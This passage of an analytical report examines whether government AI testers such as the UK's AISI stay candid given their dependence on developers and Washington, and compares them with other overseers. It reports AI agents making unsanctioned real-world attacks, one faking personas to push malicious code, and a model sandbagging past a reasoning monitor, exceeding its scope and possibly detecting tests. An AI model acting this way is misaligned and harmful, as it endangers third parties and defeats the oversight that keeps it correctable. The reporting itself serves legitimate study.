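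On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers new models until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, had reportedly also helped stop CAISI from publishing. A senior American official said Washington wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with its partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, which retold the report, the companies had to choose between excluding AISI and displeasing the White House.

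Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) took these to be the models Politico meant and described Anthropic's withholding of Opus 5.5 as its second refusal in a month. But ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express.

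British officials played down the dispute. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that they insisted the two countries were working closely together, and the government did not criticise Anthropic. Officials negotiated in private, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said the talks had extended from the United Nations in New York to a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland.

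On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. In a speech the next day, Narayan said that Britain had been working to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that AISI was now testing the latest generation. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The two companies in Politico's report were OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example doesn't show that either had resumed sharing.

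NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, called the change a win for the prime minister. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

On 13 October de Zoete acknowledged to Byrne's committee that AISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model, even if AISI considers it dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole system was voluntary for now, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). The next day the committee announced a long-term inquiry into AI safety and governance in UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

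### Which claims rest on unnamed sources

Much of this account first came from anonymous officials. The Financial Times attributed its story to people familiar with the matter, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). Politico had two unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the companies immediately answered questions about its story, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. For the October reversal, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relied on the Telegraph and had no comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic.

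| Claim | Unnamed sources | Evidence on the record |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | People familiar with the matter | De Zoete's letter |
| The White House asked two developers to hold models back | One person familiar with the matter, one senior US official and, later, one British official | None that names the request |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | None cited for the cause | Anthropic's launch announcement, which mentions coordination with the US government |
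| AISI also missed Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Politico's sources, as Kelly read them | None |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph's report; later coverage names no source for it | Narayan's assurance that AISI can test the latest models |

The request is fairly well supported, because officials of both governments confirmed it and Narayan's speech makes little sense without it. The third claim, that the request led Anthropic to exclude AISI, is weaker. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states it as fact, but Mint says only that the company "appears to have followed" the request. None of these accounts establishes when the White House made the request, and a request made after 1 September couldn't have caused a decision taken by then.

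### Whether Anthropic was retaliating

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was punishing the AI Security Institute (AISI). On 4 August, four weeks before the launch of Mythos 5.1, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. If a developer withheld its next model because of such a report, testers would have good reason to fear losing access as described in the worked example.

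A refusal that follows an unflattering report is poor evidence of retaliation. AISI publishes findings regularly, and many of them are unwelcome to some developer, so almost any refusal would come within a few months of an unflattering report, whatever the reason for the refusal.

Anthropic's treatment of other organisations is more informative. According to de Zoete's letter, no one else outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 either, and a wish to punish AISI would not obviously explain excluding them all. ENISA was refused Mythos 5.1 even though it had published no unflattering findings about Mythos and had begun testing Mythos 5 only around 10 September. ENISA's case is weak evidence by itself, because it had struggled for months to get any version.

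AISI's testers had also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions in August, according to TNW, and OpenAI still let AISI test Astra before its release in September. Companies may react differently to criticism, but Anthropic had already disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations, so AISI's report was not the first bad news about the models' behaviour.

Anthropic's launch announcement also suggests that Washington had a role in limiting access. According to enikos.gr, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Anthropic published this before the Financial Times and Politico ran their stories, so it did not invent the explanation in response to them. The US government was already restricting foreign access to Mythos through export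 controls in June, before AISI published its findings in August.

The American explanation also has a weakness, because if the policy covered every new frontier model, it does not explain why AISI got early access to Astra. The US may have finished reviewing Astra first, OpenAI may not have followed the policy, or Mythos may have been a special case because of the earlier controls. Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision in detail, and Bloomberg reported that the company gave AISI no explanation.

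Retaliation is therefore unlikely, though a company annoyed with AISI might have welcomed an official reason to exclude it. Retaliation would be more plausible if, after the White House withdrew its request, Anthropic gave later models to other foreign testers but not to AISI. A message linking the refusal to the August report would be much better evidence.

### What a refusal can show about dependence

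AISI could do little once a model was withheld, as the dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed. It could not go to court or delay the release, so it needed ministers to plead its case in Washington. The ISC at least had a statute to cite when the government refused it witnesses.

AISI's access also turned out to depend on the US government, as well as on the companies whose models it tests. If the US government decides who gets a model regardless of what AISI has written, the incentive in the worked example to soften reports disappears, because a harsh report doesn't raise the risk of exclusion.

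But the pressure may instead affect what is said about Washington. The British government's mild response to the White House request could be deference. It could also have been sensible diplomacy, and access was reportedly restored within three weeks of Politico's report. Neither explanation is much evidence of how rigorously AISI tests models.

AISI continued to criticise the industry. In a November letter, it warned the prime minister that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. However, a warning about the whole industry is less likely to anger any one developer than a report on a particular model's failure.

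Counting refusals wouldn't show how often testers keep quiet, because developers have no reason to exclude a tester that never offends them. Using the invented figures from the worked example, suppose a testing office makes ten harsh findings and publishing each one carries a 0.3 risk of permanent exclusion. If it tries to publish all ten, its chance of still having access at the end is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. If it publishes none, it avoids that risk. An office with an unbroken record of access may have a good relationship with developers, or it may have suppressed every finding that would have upset them.

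The number of refusals in Britain is unknown because ministers don't routinely say which models AISI has tested or asked for. Findings that a tester chose not to publish are even harder to trace. The documents missing from the ISC's 2007 inquiry came out because Mohamed knew how he had been treated and had lawyers who could go to court. But when a tester leaves a flaw out of its report to stay on good terms with a developer, the people the flaw might harm don't know there is anything to ask for. The evidence would be in the tester's drafts, its private messages to the developer or the memory of someone who worked there.

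## What published AI test reports show about access and candour

Published test reports show which unwelcome findings testers were willing to publish, and some describe how much access the testers had. They can't reveal findings that testers left out. Most of the recent evidence is British, because CAISI has published very little since June 2026. Some of it comes from developers' system cards and company posts.

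### What each kind of access adds

A tester who can only send prompts to a model and read its answers has black-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also classes access to helpful-only models as black-box, because the tester still sees only outputs. The same applies to a model tested without its classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

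Even without refusals and filters, rare behaviour is easy to miss. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), and one who asks 3,000 times still has a 5 percent chance. With grey-box access, a tester can read the probability the model assigns to each next piece of text and calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. Grey-box access may also allow fine-tuning, extra training on the tester's own examples that can bring out abilities prompts alone don't. White-box access also lets testers search the model's internal calculations for knowledge that never reaches the output. Deeper access makes theft easier, however, since an outsider may be able to deduce parts of a model's design from the probabilities.

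Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can help a tester tell a model that can't do a task from one that isn't trying. This evidence may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects. Its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it cheats on tests of its own accord. But the result gives testers less reason to trust a poor score just because the reasoning looks honest.

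A developer's internal documents help testers interpret what they see. AISI found phrases in Astra's reasoning that it couldn't understand, and expected some to make sense to a reader who knew, for example, how OpenAI classifies cybersecurity requests. Documents also let testers compare their results with the developer's. OpenAI once assured METR, the private evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but that is less useful than seeing the results.

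### Short and inconsistent access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, another private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given three weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer window causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model during it, so testers could spend a month on a version that differs considerably from the one customers get.

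*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the wider complaint that when developers share non-public information with outside assessors, they usually do so under individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the first, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

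Several contributors to that paper work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain business from its proposals. Two of Charnock's co-authors, Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood, also contributed to it, so the two January papers aren't fully independent. But the Sonnet 4.5 example comes from Anthropic's own account, and a developer has little reason to understate the time it gave testers.

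### Some tests compared

AISI and CAISI began with joint reports on named models, which according to AISI covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. In 2025 the public accounts of testing came largely from developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. CyberScoop listed what the companies said they had given the two governments.

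The table shows who published the results rather than whether the developer may review a draft, because that depends on contracts that are mostly unpublished. A dash marks a detail missing from the accounts cited here.

| Test | Time allowed | Access | Published by | Adverse findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, by AISI and CAISI (2024) | — | Before release | The two institutes | — |
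| ChatGPT Agent, by CAISI (2025) | — | Early access, then the released product | OpenAI | Two new vulnerabilities; an attack using them worked about half the time |
| Biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, by AISI (2025) | — | Safeguard prototypes, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance, safety monitors | OpenAI | Not itemised; OpenAI reported security improvements |
| Claude models, by AISI and CAISI (2025) | — | Models at several stages of development; the classifier against jailbreaks | Anthropic | Attacks using hidden prompts; a new universal jailbreak |
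| Claude Mythos Preview, by AISI (April 2026) | — | — | AISI | Much better at multi-step simulated cyberattacks |
| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, by AISI (September 2026) | "Limited", no figure | Raw reasoning; summaries often missing | OpenAI | Abilities that could help it evade monitoring |
| GPT-6 Astra's conduct in simulations, by AISI (September 2026) | — | Before release, with cyber classifiers off | OpenAI and AISI | Unsanctioned attacks, more often than earlier models |

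The ChatGPT Agent test shows why testers need enough time. CAISI's team at first thought the two vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. After further analysis, it found a way past those protections by also hijacking the AI agent. An attacker could then have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. If the team had had to stop after the first few days, it might have reported both vulnerabilities as harmless.

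Some adverse findings are also worse for a developer than others. A broken safeguard is plainly bad news. A report that Mythos Preview is unusually good at hacking alarms governments, but it also shows customers that the model is powerful.

### Unwelcome results that AISI published

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AI agents had been attempting a hacking exercise with internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. AISI reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of them. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer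 refused.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI published this within a week, named both developers and admitted its own mistakes. Some of its prompts had led agents to wrongly conclude that they could solve the exercise only by going outside its scope. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, and AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone.

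The August report is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because AISI could hardly have kept the incident quiet. The maintainer had already seen the malicious code, and AISI had to contact GitHub, which hosts the project, to clean up. AISI's admissions about its own set-up make it unlikely that the incident was a stunt to advertise the developers' models, though the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected this.

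The September result on Astra is better evidence, because the attacks took place in a simulation and no outsider would have known about them. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target will later install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

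This seems to conflict with OpenAI's system card, which describes Astra as "better aligned" than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's evidence included a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results may be right, since a model could behave better in ordinary work and worse in a hacking exercise with its filters off.

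AISI also warned that Astra might have noticed the simulation and behaved differently because of it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) had described test scenarios that none of the models tested could reliably tell from real use, but that was five months before Astra's release. AISI published the finding even though a tester could have used this uncertainty as an excuse to drop it.

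OpenAI doesn't seem to have resisted. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* covered the attacks as part of the news of the model's release, apparently drawing on OpenAI's own system card. AISI published its post on 28 September, 25 days after the release. AISI may therefore have repeated a finding that OpenAI had already accepted, which takes less courage than publishing one a developer wanted to suppress.

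An office under what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture would be very unlikely to have published the August and September findings. But these findings are much weaker evidence against milder deference, because both were serious. In the worked example, an office that feared losing access still published its most serious findings and left out the moderate ones.

Moderately serious findings are therefore a better test of candour, and at least one is public. During AISI's tests, up to 80 percent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. AISI warned that this could undermine monitoring if it continued after release. A cautious tester might mention such a fixable, mildly embarrassing problem only in private, but OpenAI published it in the system card. AISI also reported in July that every model in one set of cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat, although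 it spread that criticism across all the developers it tested.

### Findings, wording and tests that readers can't see

In the two years to December 2025, AISI studied more than 30 advanced systems. The titles and summaries of its blog posts up to then name only five closed models it had evaluated: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, and Anthropic's Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Other results went into system cards, research papers and a report on general trends. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), testers could get around the safeguards of every system, and protection varied between companies.

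A general statement like that informs the public without singling out individual companies. AISI may have had good reasons for not publishing more, such as a weakness that the developer hadn't fixed or a minor update with nothing new to report. Outsiders don't know how many unwelcome findings there were, so they can't calculate what share AISI published.

Softened wording is equally hard to detect. OpenAI's system card states that AISI "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". That may be accurate, because AISI had measured abilities that could help Astra evade monitors but hadn't tested whether it succeeds. But OpenAI controls the card, and only AISI's draft would show who chose the words. OpenAI does record its changes to the card. Six days after release, it added that observing no failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable.

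AISI ran out of time to test Astra on longer tasks with monitors watching, and OpenAI released the model without those tests. The model's card mentions this gap. In the case of Mythos 5.1, the public learned from the press that AISI hadn't received the model before release.

### Whether testing changed a release

No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a launch because of AISI's or CAISI's results. Such a case could easily stay hidden, because a model that is never released usually has no system card. CAISI has tested models that remained unreleased, and outsiders don't know whether its findings were part of the reason.

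Repairs are better documented. OpenAI credits the two institutes with security improvements to its products, and the British government says AISI helps companies fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used. But CAISI ran its test attacks on ChatGPT Agent after its release, when customers were already using it. Developers also have more reason to announce the advice they followed than the advice they rejected.

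AISI published its latest results too late for them to affect a launch publicly. On 1 December 2026 it reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

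AISI gave extensive caveats. The models' safeguards were off, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog". It had explained that its tests measured a minimum, so it probably meant that better tools or bigger budgets would produce higher scores, although the wording could also suggest withheld results.

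OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's explanation that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards and required extra checks for wider access. OpenAI didn't attribute those measures to AISI's test. The publication had a clearer effect on advice to possible victims, with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre telling organisations to reassess their defences and treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

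### Covert tests that needed no permission

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested the public versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They randomly assigned two of the services to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk reported on the tests when GAO released the results on 18 November.

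All four services sometimes refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators still obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience, and judged the resulting plans largely viable.

GAO had no early access, so developers had none to withdraw. Because the companies didn't know who was asking, they couldn't give the investigators a more cautious model than other customers got. Covert testing also covers defences such as account suspension, which an approved tester may never encounter.

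But GAO could test these services only after their public release, and it had no access to helpful-only models. OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from, a fair question given the outside sources. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the services. The results were at least five months old when they were published, a long time for products that change so often.

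All four developers responded to GAO in writing, and GAO dealt with their objections publicly, so readers can learn what the developers disputed and what GAO conceded. AISI and CAISI could likewise publish developers' comments on draft reports, with technical secrets removed, to give readers some idea of how much a developer had tried to change.

GAO's detailed findings don't identify the individual services, and GAO kept its prompts and methods secret. The Kimi K3 assessment by AISI and CAISI also left American models unnamed. GAO left out names even though it had no access to protect, so such omissions are poor evidence of deference to developers.

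## Counts and surveys of overseers' closeness to those they oversee

Social scientists have counted the hearings overseers hold and the violations they record, and have surveyed overseers about how they regard the people they oversee. Some of the most useful results come from nursing homes and restaurants, where overseers don't need security clearances.

### Hearings, bills and length of service

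Zegart counted the hearings that 15 congressional committees held in five separate years between 1985 and 2005. The intelligence committees ranked at the bottom in four of the five years. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, open and closed, while Energy and Commerce held 77 and Foreign Affairs 104. The Senate Intelligence Committee considered about 6 bills a year over the whole period, compared with 118 for Foreign Relations and 241 for Commerce.

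These figures are only a rough guide, because a busy committee can still be deferential. The count of bills is probably the less fair of the two, because the Commerce Committee legislates for whole industries while the intelligence committees deal with a few agencies. Closed hearings are also hard to classify. The Lugar Center's *House Committee on Intelligence (Permanent Select)* (2020) lists 24 hearings under the chairman Adam Schiff, but many closed sessions have titles such as "Ongoing intelligence activities", and the centre has to presume what they were about. But Zegart's interviews support her counts. Nearly all of the more than 80 officials, legislators and staff she spoke to thought oversight was bad and getting worse.

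Zegart, in *Eyes on Spies*, blames Congress as an institution rather than particular parties or people. Her explanation for weak oversight, scarce electoral rewards rather than capture, also fits her figures on who served and for how long:

| | Intelligence | Armed Services | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators who served ten years or more on the committee, 1975–2008 | 15% | 30% | 31% |
| House members who served that long | 5% | 32% | 23% |
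| Change in Senate committee staff, 1977–2007 | Down 15% | Up 59% | Roughly none |

Influential senators had also lost interest. In 1987, 73 percent of the Senate committee's members held top leadership posts in the chamber, but by 2007 only 33 percent did. Mostly, members left the committee, which looks more like neglect than identification with the intelligence world, since members who saw themselves as part of that world might be expected to stay. But neglect can also lead to deference, because a member who never learns the subject has little choice but to accept the agency's account. One committee aide estimated that fewer than half of the members came in to read the classified material.

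Counts of hearings also leave out cases where a committee objected but was overruled. In 2004 Rockefeller revealed that the Senate Intelligence Committee had voted twice, with bipartisan support, to end a secret satellite programme, and that the appropriations committees had overruled it. Members complained that intelligence officials routinely bypassed them and went to the appropriators, who had far less time for the subject. Senator Kit Bond said that the appropriators usually spent about twenty minutes on the whole intelligence bill.

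Supporters of term limits on the intelligence committees said the limits would stop the agencies from co-opting members. Zegart doubts that this was the real reason, because Congress never set such limits for the armed services committees, which presumably face the same danger. But the danger may be smaller there, because journalists and campaigners can watch those committees much more easily. Long service doesn't make every member deferential. Ron Wyden had been on the Senate committee for 12 years when he questioned Clapper in 2013. The eight-year limit, which the Senate abolished in 2005, would have removed him by then.

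### Advocates and critics

The political scientist Loch Johnson (2008) sorts the legislators who oversee intelligence into four types. "Ostriches" would rather not know what the agencies are doing, "cheerleaders" promote the agencies, "lemon-suckers" consistently find fault with them, and "guardians" support them but keep examining their budgets and operations. Senator John Stennis was an ostrich in 1973, when he said "No, no, my boy, don't tell me" as the CIA's director tried to tell him about operations abroad.

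The types are useful descriptions, but they depend on the scholar's judgement, and members change type. In a 2003 paper for the Wilson Center, Johnson gave several examples of committee chairmen who changed. Richard Shelby "didn't do much" at first, according to a senior aide, but became a fierce critic after the CIA's director failed to invite him to a naming ceremony. Barry Goldwater and Edward Boland both became tougher after clashing with William Casey over Nicaragua.

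Porter Goss, a former CIA officer, went from critic to advocate when George W. Bush replaced Bill Clinton. The timing suggests party loyalty, but one of his complaints about the Clinton administration was that it neglected intelligence, and someone who identified with the CIA might well have made the same complaint. Johnson also credits Goss's committee with some hard-hitting reports.

Johnson named five of nine Senate chairmen and four of eight House chairmen as strong leaders of oversight. He counted energetic advocates as well as critics, so the figures provide little evidence about deference. He also cites Joel Aberbach's finding that "most oversight takes place in a general advocacy context" across Congress. If legislators usually promote the agencies they oversee, a friendly intelligence committee may not be unusual, and secrecy may have little to do with its friendliness.

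Dedicated overseers were not always sceptical either. Johnson ranks David Boren and Lee Hamilton among the activists. They chaired the two committees around the time of the Iran-contra affair, in which White House staff secretly used money from arms sales to Iran to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Both men at first believed White House staff who told them no such operation existed.

### Asking inspectors and auditors

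Researchers can survey overseers about closeness directly. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied government inspectors of Australian nursing homes and found that capture involved three statistically distinct attitudes. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with the problems that homes faced in meeting the standards, and some weren't inclined to be tough. An inspector could score high on one of these and low on another.

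Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. But a past job in the industry didn't predict whether inspectors identified or sympathized with it, though hoping for a future job there did.

In the survey, neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' career histories explained much about how toughly they enforced the rules. An inspector could feel close to the industry and still report its failings. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on a person's background, and that restricting moves between the agency and the industry was a flawed policy.

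They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. These departures could make an office more lenient even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an office starts with equal numbers of tough and lenient inspectors. Each year 20 percent of the tough ones and 10 percent of the lenient ones leave, and the agency replaces them with equal numbers of each. The tough inspectors' share will gradually fall from a half to a third. A researcher surveying current staff would find a lenient office and might wrongly conclude that the industry had won the inspectors over.

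Auditors have a similar problem, since they need to know a client well to audit it properly. Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed 252 practising auditors. Those who identified more strongly with a client were more likely to go along with the client's preferred position. More experienced auditors, and those who identified more with their own profession, were less likely to do so. Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, got similar results from 141 auditors at smaller Swedish firms, and found that identification was also associated with other practices that reduce audit quality.

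Identifying with a client may make auditors give in, but the correlation has other possible explanations. An auditor who has given in several times may come to think well of the client in order to justify it. Or the client may be honest and competent, which gives the auditor good reason both to like it and to accept its position. Both surveys also relied on auditors' own answers, and the Australian study shows how much answers can differ from conduct.

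### Examiners who work inside banks

American regulators have long kept examiners permanently inside the largest banks. This lets the examiners see a lot, but it also means they work among the bank's employees. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision.

Common Dreams (2014) republished an investigation that made Beim's 27-page report widely known. Beim wrote that a number of people believed supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks" and had therefore been less aggressive in finding and following up problems. Examiners were afraid to speak up in case they made a mistake or contradicted their superiors, and managers used layers of vetting to weaken findings. One supervisor described his experience as "regulatory capture". According to ICBA's *Regulatory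 Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014), officials asked Beim to remove the phrase. ICBA represents small banks, which compete with the big ones, so it had reason to welcome the story.

Beim's account is unusually good evidence of deference because it came from people inside the institution, which had asked for criticism. It is weaker evidence that working inside the banks caused the deference. His sources spoke after the crisis had shown which warnings mattered, and much of what he described, such as the fear of contradicting a superior, could just as easily have happened at the Fed's own offices.

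A review commissioned by another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), recommended moving resident examiners out of their assigned banks. According to American Banker, its main author, Jonathan Fiechter, wanted to stop them from becoming isolated there and to make supervision more consistent. Another concern was that examiners might get too close to managers or miss problems that affected several banks at once.

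The OCC planned to move hundreds of examiners, but its new head, Joseph Otting, a former banker, dropped the plan in December 2017, in his second week on the job. American Banker quotes him as calling the plan "not practical". He said the agency had taken other steps against capture, such as regularly rotating supervisors between banks. The New York Fed had begun a similar effort with its roughly 200 in-house examiners, but Financial Advisor reported that only a few had moved, citing an unnamed person who knew about the process.

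Some of the best evidence for rotation comes from restaurant inspections. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) used records of Florida inspections from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7 to 17.5 percent more violations than inspectors making their second visit. The records cover what inspectors did, so they avoid the main weakness of the surveys.

The returning inspectors may have grown friendly with the owners or stopped noticing things, or the owners may have learned what a particular inspector looks for and fixed only that. Rotation would help in all three cases. None of them has much to do with fear of losing access, because a restaurant can't shut out a state inspector who wrote a harsh report. A legal right to test AI models would therefore probably not prevent this kind of leniency. AISI could reduce some of it by moving testers from one developer's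 models to another's, though it would lose some knowledge of how a particular company's systems work with each move.

### Links between AI testers and developers

AISI recruits from British intelligence agencies and universities as well as from AI developers, according to The New York Times. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ. Counting former OpenAI and Google employees would therefore miss some of the staff's professional ties. Some testers may identify more with the security services than with developers, and may have learned their caution about publishing from those services.

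Such a count also needs a baseline. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them learned it at a developer. If 60 percent of qualified people had worked for a developer, an office of 100 that recruited without favouritism would have about 60 former developer employees, and that figure would be evidence only of where people learn the skill.

A conflict of interest requires a benefit that the developer can still give or take away, or that depends on its success, and a tester who could influence the findings. The same link can be harmless or a conflict depending on the details:

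| Link | What is on record | When it is shared expertise | When it becomes a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who came from developers | AISI employs former OpenAI and Google staff; a former Anthropic researcher briefly ran CAISI | They know how models work and have no remaining stake | They still hold shares, or have a promise of their old job |
| Staff who leave for developers | Some AISI staff call their job a "tour of duty" | They take their skills back to industry | They discuss a job while testing that company's model |
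| Shareholdings | AISI's chair sold his stake in Anthropic | – | The holder helps decide what to test or publish |
| Joint research | Britain's memoranda with Anthropic and Google DeepMind; CAISI's agreements | The two sides develop methods that neither could develop alone | The people who test the partner's models need the project to continue |
| Research money and computing | The Alignment Project's partners include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services | It pays for work by outside researchers | The testing office comes to rely on it for its own work |

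In 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, offered computing credits to the researchers the fund supports. Testers' salaries don't depend on the fund, but a manager who wants it to grow has a reason to stay on good terms with its partners, much as the ministers who signed the British memoranda do.

Joint research may be the hardest of these links to judge. Under CAISI's 2026 agreements, the same small office may do research with a company one month and test its models the next. The joint work can still improve the tests. A sensible precaution would be to keep people who work on a joint project out of decisions about what to publish on that company's models.

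Departures probably deserve more attention than arrivals, since the Australian survey linked identification and sympathy to the hope of a future job. Bank regulators offer a possible model. According to Mondaq's summary of a review, GAO criticised the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller American banks, because it had no process for deciding when to review the work of examiners who had accepted jobs at banks it regulated. When a tester leaves for a company whose models they tested, AISI and CAISI could have a colleague reread the tester's recent reports on that company, along with the drafts. This would take little effort and wouldn't stop anyone from changing jobs.

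### A survey of government AI testers

A survey of AISI and CAISI staff could use questions similar to those the nursing-home inspectors and auditors answered. It should ask testers how strongly they identify with the developers whose models they test, with their own profession and with the government, and whether they hope to work for a developer. It should also ask whether they have ever dropped or softened a finding, and why, since deferring to a minister's wishes is a different problem from fearing the loss of access to the next model. The survey should include former staff, because the most critical testers may already have left.

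An outside body would have to run the survey and keep the answers anonymous. Even then, in an office of 100 people, a reader could probably identify someone from their job and previous employer. The answers would be more valuable if researchers could compare them with changes between draft and final reports, since attitudes alone explained so little of the inspectors' behavior.

The small numbers would also make the results hard to interpret. Suppose that 15 of 100 testers hope to join a developer, and that 4 of them admit softening a finding, compared with 10 of the other 85. The rates would be 27 percent and 12 percent, but even if hoping for such a job made no difference, chance would put at least 4 of the 14 admissions in the smaller group about 13 percent of the time. Repeating the survey every year would help, especially if it followed the same people before and after they decided to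 look for a job in the industry.

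## Experiments on auditors chosen and paid by those they audit

Unlike a survey, an experiment can establish whether closeness to a client makes an auditor lenient, if researchers change the terms on which some auditors work and choose those auditors' clients at random. The best example comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the auditors measured pollution from factories.

### How factories bought their audits

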